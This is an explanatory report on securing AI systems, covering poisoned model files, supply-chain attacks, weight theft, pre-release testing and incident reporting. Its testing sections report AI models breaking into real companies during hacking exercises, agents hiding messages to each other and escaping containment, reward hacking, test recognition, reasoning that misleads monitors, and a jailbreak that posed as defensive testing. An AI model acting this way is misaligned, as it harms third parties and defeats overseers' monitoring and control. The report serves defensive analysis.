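The shop with the refund agent starts from a model that somebody else trained, so its first security problem is the file that holds the model's weights. Weights are numbers, but some common file formats for storing them can also hold code that runs when the file is opened, so the shop could run a stranger's program before it ever uses the model.

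In February 2025 Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs described two such models in *Malicious ML models discovered on Hugging Face platform*. The scanner on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, had not flagged either file.

The best remedy is a format that can store only numbers. This is secure by design, because the file cannot contain malicious instructions and the company no longer has to recognise them. Booth and colleagues give malware scanning high priority but mention safer formats only as something to consider, under a low-priority task about build tools. A company that downloads models from strangers should probably reverse that order. If a model comes only in an older format, the company still needs to scan the file and should open it first on an isolated machine. A numbers-only format also does not protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

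### Compromised libraries, signatures and inventories

AI developers depend on software libraries that other people write and update. An attacker who takes over one library can reach everyone who installs the next version. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software, which stayed available for about five hours. According to the Nx maintainers' security advisory, the code gathered passwords and access keys from programmers' computers and posted them publicly. It also tried to get AI coding assistants on those computers to help with the search.

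AI models can now also start such incidents. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. The test was supposed to be a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

Booth and colleagues recommend several measures that would limit the damage from a case like Nx. Companies should verify the origin and integrity of each component before using it, then scan and test it. They should keep development environments separate so that one infected machine does not expose the rest. They should also search constantly for passwords and keys that staff have left in readable form, which leaves less to steal if a malicious library does get in.

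A developer that signs its model files lets customers check who published them and whether anyone has altered them since. If someone replaces the model on a download site, the check will reveal it. Booth and colleagues want signatures or hashes for the model, its components and its documentation, and a signature on every later change. But a valid signature doesn't show whether the model was poisoned before it was signed, and an attacker who steals the signing key can sign anything.

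An inventory of software components, known as a software bill of materials, is most useful after someone discovers a problem. On the day of the Nx attack, a company with an accurate inventory could look up which of its products used the affected versions instead of having to search for them.

Governments have begun to extend these inventories to AI. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for AI systems, which supplements the ordinary software inventory because AI systems are also software. The list has seven groups of information (Infosecurity Magazine, *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*), including the models a system uses and the datasets from its whole lifecycle (CyberScoop). For the ordinary inventory, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026)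 replaces a US list from 2021 and expressly covers AI software.

The AI list is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). A more basic weakness is that an inventory can list a dataset whose contents nobody knows. Security researchers publish lists of software library versions with known flaws, so a company can learn a lot from a library's name and version number, but it can currently learn much less from the name of a training dataset.

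### Guarding the weights

When model weights are stolen, the owner still has the file and may not notice the theft. Like publishing the weights, stealing them is irreversible.

Booth and colleagues recommend allowing only indirect access to weights, so that staff and programs send requests to a service that runs the model without ever handling the file themselves. They suggest that developers consider blocking direct human access altogether. They also recommend storing weights apart from training data and adding measures in proportion to the risk, such as encrypting the weights, requiring several people to approve any access, and using machines with no network connection.

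Developers can also slow the theft of model weights by capping how fast data can leave their secure network, because the files are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it out would take at least 44 hours at a cap of 100 megabits per second, and more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second. This gives security staff time to notice the transfer if they are monitoring the network.

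All of these measures conflict with using the model. A developer that serves millions of customers has to load the weights onto many machines, often in several data centres, and its researchers need to experiment on them. A machine with no network connection is suitable for storing a backup but not for running a chatbot. Secrecy is pointless once a developer has published its weights, although it still needs to stop anyone from tampering with the official copy.

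### RAND's five security levels

The protection a developer needs depends on who might attack. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attack that a developer's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
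| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level is defined by outcomes, so a developer cannot reach one by buying a set of products. The scale therefore reflects actual security, but a developer's level is hard to verify. A company can show that it has installed encryption, but it cannot easily show that a hundred skilled people working for a year would fail to get past its defenses. Nevo and colleagues did list measures for each level, and concluded that developers could not reach level 5 at the time without government help.

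Developers' public statements suggest that they have aimed for the middle of RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls, including approval by two people for access to weights and limits on outgoing traffic. Under the company's policy, these protections were meant to guard against criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees, but not against highly sophisticated insiders or state programmes that target the company specifically. That is close to RAND's level 3 for outsiders and somewhat below it for insiders.

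The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale to recommend security level 2 for most of its capability thresholds, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations apply when a model crosses a threshold, so they do not show what level the company had reached.

Both statements come from the companies themselves and are more than a year old. The models have since become much more capable, and therefore more attractive to the state attackers that Anthropic's 2025 protections did not cover.

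### What the October 2026 incidents reached

Two events in October 2026 led to alarm about stolen models, though neither company found that anyone had taken weights.

Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intruders did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

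The incident is consistent with Anthropic keeping its weights well apart from its office software. It is only weak evidence that the separation would hold against a determined thief, because the public accounts do not establish how hard the agents tried to get across it, and the information about what they did not reach comes from Anthropic itself. A breach of business systems is also harmful, because someone who has read a company's internal messages knows who approves access to what and can write a convincing request in a colleague's name.

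On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

Whatever the court decides, encryption and traffic limits would not hinder the kind of attack alleged. People in a conference room discuss training methods, release plans and security weaknesses, all of which a competitor or foreign government could use without touching the weights. The accusation also involves insiders, whom Anthropic's 2025 policy only partly covered. An engineer already has a badge, a laptop and colleagues' trust, so requiring a second person's approval protects against insiders better than stronger locks do.

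### Does AI need security controls of its own?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, thinks AI companies' first failing is neglect of ordinary security. McKinney and Python (2026) argue in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that long-established precautions could have prevented AI models from breaking into outside websites during tests, and that poor monitoring kept developers from noticing most of the breaches until long afterwards. Skeath and Cooper-Ponte, lawyers who advise companies on compliance, see a similar pattern in regulation. They write in *Updating Cybersecurity Fundamentals for the Frontier AI Era* that many of regulators' new expectations build on established fundamentals and do not require entirely new frameworks.

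SP 800-218A gives this view some support. Of its 48 tasks, 42 come from the general software framework, and it adds nothing about AI to ten of those. The documented incidents support it too. The Nx attackers stole passwords and Cathedral's agents came in through a supplier's software, both problems that a security officer would have recognised in 2015.

However, counting tasks treats them as equally difficult. Four of the six new tasks concern training data, where the defences are weakest. Booth and colleagues explain that AI blurs the boundary between code and data that ordinary security relies on. A reviewer can check a suspicious program line by line, but can't find a backdoor by reading a model's billions of weights. After the Nx attack, a company could install a clean version the same day, whereas a developer that finds poisoned pretraining data may have to retrain the model. The break-ins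 that McKinney and Python discuss happened during testing, so they provide little evidence about poisoned data.

RAND's guide combines the two approaches by starting with baseline controls for every system and then adding stage-specific ones. That order makes sense for a company with a limited budget, because attackers are known to exploit ordinary weaknesses, while the evidence on poisoning from Souly, Hu, Graf and their colleagues comes from experiments. However, real poisoning attacks may be undercounted, because a successful backdoor would stay hidden, while stolen passwords tend to be discovered. A company that only buys a model can reasonably leave most of the poisoning problem to its supplier and ask what the supplier did about it. A developer that trains a model has to deal with poisoning itself, before pretraining starts.

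## What do tests before release find, and what do they miss?

Developers have to run a finished model to learn how it will behave, even if they have screened its data and guarded its weights well. Such tests have exposed problems in time to fix them. In 2026 they also missed some serious ones, and several models attacked real companies during testing.

### Abilities, tendencies and whole systems

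A capability test measures the most a model can do. Testers usually switch off the filters that customers will face, to find out what the model could do for someone who got around them. OpenAI did this before it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%. Old flaws may have appeared in a model's training data, so OpenAI added a test built from flaws of the previous three months. Because Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, that test can no longer show whether the next model is better at exploiting known flaws.

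An alignment test measures what a model tends to do, especially whether it stays within the limits its developer and users intended. One of OpenAI's tests gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time.

Red teams first attack the model alone, looking for prompts that get past its refusals, and then attack the whole system with its filters and instructions in place. The results can differ widely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs inside ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

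The online shop with the refund agent needs both kinds of result. A red team that attacks only the model can check the risk register's guess that 10% of invalid requests would succeed. The team can check the residual figure of 2% only by attacking the agent with the refund service connected.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with the developers' filters off. Until recently, it also gave them open internet access in some hacking exercises. One exercise in July 2026, with seven models and 122 runs, went badly wrong, as described below.

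In the United States, the Commerce Department signed agreements in early May 2026 to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to Fortune (2026), these added to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, though the announcement later disappeared from the department's website. A government can also influence a release without publishing any test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) records that the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, it then started with a small group of trusted partners. (A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model.)

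### Which findings led to a fix?

In February 2026, while Claude Mythos Preview was being trained, Anthropic staff noticed that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to a checkpoint from before this behavior appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed, losing three days of training.

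OpenAI responded to Astra's hacking ability with stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The model still has the ability, so safety depends on those controls working. The 48% result for GPT-5.6 Sol came after that model had reached its first users in June, because OpenAI built the test only after an incident in July.

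Anthropic also had a warning that it did not act on. It trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle blocks it. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. In its September assessment, Anthropic called removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. The choice was defensible on the evidence at the time, which is worrying because it means the tests were too noisy to distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

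### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Like checkpoint tests, tests before release can miss an ability that poor prompts or short runs fail to bring out. Refusals can also hide abilities, so OpenAI counted them as successes in some of its tests of Astra to get a cautious upper estimate.

Long test runs are especially important. The Claude models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a one-hour test would have ended long before the worst behaviour. Testing one agent at a time can also mislead. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents on separate tasks found ways to leave each other messages, and together they carried out attacks they might not have managed alone.

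Testers also have to think of the right situation. Before its incidents, Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one, but there will be other situations that nobody has thought of yet.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, it will pass the test and then misbehave with customers. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. Anthropic expects auditing to get harder as models become more capable, partly because the models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it.

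Developers look for this partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. That method may be getting less reliable. Campus Technology reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears there.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that correctly concludes that nothing around it is real may do things it would not do to a real company. A tester who sees only the final score cannot tell whether the test overstated or understated the danger.

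OpenAI's 0% result for Astra therefore warrants some caution. After the July incident, the company was already training its next models against the behaviours involved, so a test based on that incident is weaker evidence of how a model would behave in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

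### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss a rare failure. If a failure happens in a fraction p of uses, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still possible | Failures a day at 10 million uses |
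|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A model that completes 10,000 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day at 10 million uses a day. That would hardly matter if each failure were a clumsy joke, but even one set of working instructions for making a nerve agent would be too many. To rule out more than one such failure a day, a developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

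The calculation also assumes that each trial is an independent sample of real use. Ten thousand rewordings of one question provide far less evidence than ten thousand independent trials would.

Tests of agents are much smaller than this, because each run can take hours. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face, and none of eight Claude models attacked. A ninth, which the company had deliberately trained to cheat, attacked in 38% of runs, with an interval of roughly 26% to 52%. About 50 runs would produce an interval that wide. If the other models also had about 50 runs each, their true attack rates could still be as high as nearly 6%.

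### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query than the pass or fail of an ordinary trial. It estimates the probability that the query produces the harmful output, called the "elicitation probability", for instance by sending the query many times. A query that produces that output once in 10,000 attempts has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and will almost certainly look safe in a single trial.

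The method then looks at how quickly the worst cases get worse as the number of queries grows. Suppose that a developer tests 1,000 queries. The most dangerous 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10^−6), and the most dangerous 0.1% have one of at least one in 10,000 (10^−4). A tenfold increase in the number of queries has shrunk the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase:

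| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

In symbols, if Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from a line fitted to the ten worst queries in the test. In the invented example, k is about 0.18. Even if the developer has not seen a harmful answer, the forecast shows that one is likely at scale, and the developer can start patching with the worst queries.

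To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the worst query in much larger ones. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ones, did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

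A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but an estimate that accurate is often enough to tell a remote risk from a likely one. A more serious problem is that the method assumes test queries come from the same population as real ones. An attacker who adapts to each refusal breaks that assumption, and so does a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. With only ten data points, an unlucky sample can also tilt the whole line. The check didn't cover use at the scale of ten million queries a day, which is more than 100 times the largest number it included. The method suits a chatbot that answers short questions better than an agent that works for 20 hours, because repeating each of those runs thousands of times is impractical.

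### Tests that reached real companies

Everything so far treats a test as a safe place to discover danger. In the summer of 2026, that turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic has identified four incidents in which a Claude model got into real outside systems during a test. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

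Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, assumed the exercise included it and carried on in all four runs, reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package mentioned earlier, and 15 outside systems installed it in under an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out the target was real. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

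Anthropic found these cases only because OpenAI's disclosure of its own incident in July prompted a search. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs searched, or about one in 23,500. The rate was presumably much higher among runs with an open connection and an unreachable target. Before the search, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, and a random sample of 1,000 of these runs would have had a 96% chance of including none of the six. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

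Anthropic's explanation changed after further investigation. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been given false information. The September assessment concluded that the models were also misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly. To test this, researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited in clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's better conduct may have been luck, because it continued its attack in most reruns.

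A separate incident supports the later explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the July exercise mentioned above, in which the institute deliberately opened the internet connection. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. A mistaken belief about internet access therefore cannot explain all of Mythos 5's behaviour.

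Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Afterwards, the company built simulated versions of the incidents and ran them on eight models:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
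| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models do better than Mythos 5 on both measures, but the models rank quite differently on the two, so neither would work as a general score for alignment. The rates are also probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, which was correct in these tests but wrong in the original incidents. A model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation is more dangerous to people outside the test than one that correctly recognises an evaluation.

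Google and Meta had similar cases. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, using login details from public software repositories in two cases and guessing a password in the third. They took no information, apparently because they had determined that these were the wrong systems. Google, which had not disclosed the incident before the press reported it, said the model "acted appropriately". Stopping was certainly better than continuing, but the models had already entered the companies' systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) reports that Meta's model, Muse Spark, exploited a vulnerability at another company.

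One testing firm, Irregular, built the exercises in the Anthropic, Google and Meta cases, so the three developers' reports of the same kind of failure are not independent warnings. The exercises probably share some of the firm's mistakes.

### A model that was never going to be released

OpenAI's incident was worse, and no configuration error explains it. The main cause was a research model intended only for internal use. During training runs in May, agents began leaving each other notes in a service that supplies software packages. By the end of the month, they had also found a way to reach the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know what it meant. They rebuilt the service and restarted the hacking tests.

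The tests included ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on those 198 tasks rebuilt their message board within days and looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face through previously unknown flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's security staff detected the activity on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

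OpenAI had powerful safeguards for its public products but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitoring works in general, because the company improved it using what it learned from this incident.

A pre-release test would not have helped, because there was no release. Rules that take effect at release, such as the 30 days of early access in the US order, have the same gap. Risk starts when a capable model first gets tools and a network connection, which may be during training. Developers therefore also need checks before internal use, and the EU's Code of Practice lets them choose that moment as a trigger point.

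### How to test a dangerous model safely

Anthropic now asks outside testers who run its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to keep the test environment offline by default and to verify that it is offline before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment, and to confirm that each task has a solution. Their prompts should give boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims that may prove false ("You do not have internet access"). A live monitor should stop any run that goes out of bounds.

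A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran a monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But OpenAI's agents often wrote that they were attacking real systems, so reading their reasoning would have helped. A cautious tester would run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

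The Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that ordinary precautions could have prevented the break-ins fits the Irregular cases well, but it fits OpenAI's less well because the company had tested its sealed environment and the agents still got out. Live monitoring would have helped in both. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, was taken aback by how long the developers took to notice. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

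Tighter containment makes a test environment less realistic, so a model can more easily recognise it as a test, and testers may underestimate what a hacker with an internet connection could achieve. AISI had allowed internet access for this reason. It now requires staff to justify that access each time and is building controls to limit what an agent can reach.

Models used inside a company pose a further difficulty, because testing a model requires running it, so its first test is also its first risky use. It is sensible to start with short, sealed runs and few tools, and add time, tools and network access only as the results come in. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. For models of Astra's class, the rule also covers all other tool use, including everyday work by OpenAI's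 staff.

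## How does monitoring after release feed back into development?

Within days of release, users put a popular model through more situations than its developer could test in a year. Some are attackers who, unlike a red team, do not report what they find. Developers and the companies that deploy their models need ways to notice a problem, trace its cause and decide which part of the system to change.

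### What there is to watch

The operator of a chatbot can log what users type and what the model writes back. Operators of agents also need to monitor tool calls, because an agent can take a harmful action while its reply looks harmless. For example, the operator of a refund agent would want an alert whenever the agent tries to send money to a card other than the one used for the purchase.

Drift is harder to see because no single request looks wrong. Operators look for it by tracking rates over time, such as how often staff overrule the system. Sometimes errors can't be confirmed until much later. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a loan tool predicted repayment correctly. Misuse can also be spread across many requests. Someone who wants malware may ask for it in twenty innocent-looking pieces, so the operator has to examine an account's history as well as each message.

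The EU's Code of Practice, in the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, suggests gathering monitoring information from outside the operator's logs, such as through anonymous reporting channels, payments to outsiders who find flaws, and searches of public forums, software repositories and known malware. A developer that has published its model's weights depends heavily on such sources, because it cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an existing one. They normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

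Rare misuse takes a lot of work to find, even with good tools. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious attempts at misuse. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 10,090 alerts, of which only 90 will be real. If a second, independent check flags 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones, staff have to read a manageable 281 conversations, of which 81 are real. But the service now misses 19 attempts a day instead of 10.

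Staff also have to make sure monitoring covers everything it should. In 2026, outside reviewers found gaps in one leading developer's monitoring of its own AI agents, and the developer then widened its coverage.

### From an alert to a fix

When an alert arrives, staff first decide whether it is real and whether harm is continuing. If harm is continuing, they contain the problem before investigating it, usually by suspending an account or cutting off a tool. They save the logs and the exact version of the model, try to reproduce the failure and look for its cause. After choosing a lasting fix, they should turn the failure into a test for later versions, as OpenAI did after its July incident.

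The available fixes differ greatly in speed and reach. The times below are rough.

| Fix | Time needed | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account or remove a tool permission | Minutes | Who can use the system, or what it can reach | The same weakness for other users |
| Add or tighten a filter | Hours to days | Which requests and replies get through | What the model knows and tends to do |
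| Rewrite the model's standing instructions | Hours to days | Behaviour in ordinary use | Behaviour when the model ignores the instructions |
| Return to an earlier version | Hours, if it is still available | Faults that the update introduced | Faults that the earlier version already had |
| Do more post-training | Days to weeks | Learned behaviour, such as refusals | Much of what the model learned in pretraining |
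| Retrain on different data | Weeks to months | Knowledge and backdoors that came from the data | Copies of the old model that others hold |

Filters and instructions can suppress a lot of unwanted behaviour, as OpenAI's ExploitGym results showed, but the underlying tendency stays in the weights and returns if somebody runs the model without them. More training can change the behaviour itself but may disturb something else, so the developer has to repeat its tests. A rollback is attractive because people have already used the older version at scale. OpenAI rolled back a GPT-4o update in 2025.

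Sometimes a quick fix is not enough. If a signatory judges a model's systemic risk unacceptable, the Code requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. A recall does not work if the developer has published the weights.

### Misuse that developers found in operation

Some misuse becomes visible only when real attackers work persistently toward a goal. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it had detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. They split the attack into small tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the victims and built better classifiers, programs that flag suspicious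 use.

Directly asking the model to hack a company in a test would probably have missed this route. The campaign gave the developer a realistic example for building detectors and tests. The developer did not remove the model's hacking ability, which defenders also want.

Fast detection matters more as attackers automate their work. In September 2026, Google published a case in which an intruder in a cloud system used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours (cited by the Korean lawyer Lee, 2026, in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, roughly "Record theft: did it use AI?"). A team that reviewed its logs once a day could have missed the whole operation.

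Published cases are a selective record because each company sees only misuse of its own services and chooses which cases to describe. Attackers who lose their accounts can also move to an open-weight model, where nobody monitors their use.

### Who must report a serious incident, and by when?

The AI Act, the Code of Practice and California's SB 53 each require reports of some incidents. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers malfunctions as well as attacks, and includes indirect harm from an AI system (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). The deadlines below come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, the Code and the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

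| Event | AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) | SB 53 (frontier models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic |
| Widespread breach of EU law that protects individuals | 2 days | No separate deadline | Not covered |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | Only if it leads to another listed harm | 5 days | 15 days, if access to the weights leads to death or injury, or the harm is catastrophic |
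| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from loss of control, access to the weights or a catastrophic risk |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days for injuries with the same causes, or if the harm is catastrophic |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises catastrophic risk | Not listed | Not listed | 15 days |

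SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and if the model would contribute in one of the ways the law lists, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

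The differences can determine whether an incident is reported at all. If someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, a signatory to the Code would have five days to report it, while SB 53 usually wouldn't require a report. OpenAI's agents injured no one when they broke into Hugging Face. Under SB 53, a similar break-in would have to be reported only if the damage was catastrophic or the agents had deceived their developer in the way the law describes.

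The deadlines also start at different times. Article 73 requires a provider to report as soon as it establishes that a link between its system and the harm is at least reasonably likely or, for a death, as soon as it suspects a link. Its final deadlines run from the day the provider learns of the incident. The Code's deadlines run from the day the signatory learns that its model was involved, so a company that takes a month to trace a breach to its model could still be on time. Neither set of deadlines starts until the company notices something, and OpenAI's security staff noticed nothing for 68 days.

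Both EU regimes accept an incomplete first report. Signatories to the Code must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. An engineer who fixes a faulty model by overwriting it could therefore put the provider in breach. Saving a copy first would help, but the provider must still inform the authorities.

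Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that a company using a high-risk system (the deployer) takes on the provider's reporting obligations if it cannot reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. Reports usually go to the national authority of the country where the incident happened. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office now supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and receives incident reports about the systems it supervises.

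Article 73 will probably lead to few reports in the near term, because the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. It did not postpone the reporting duties for general-purpose models, as the National Law Review confirms.

### What shared records add

A report to a regulator helps other developers only if they learn about its findings. OpenAI's disclosure of its July incident, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. A good alert includes details such as the type of task, the route the agent took and what the logs looked like, so that another company can run the same search.

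Incident databases work more slowly. They let developers compare many cases and notice patterns, such as one kind of permission recurring in unrelated failures. The Code also directs signatories to check these databases for incidents involving their own models.

Not all of the reports required by law will enter these databases. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information each year from 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report, and it keeps attackers from reading about unfixed flaws. But a rival whose system has the same flaw may learn nothing useful from the published information.

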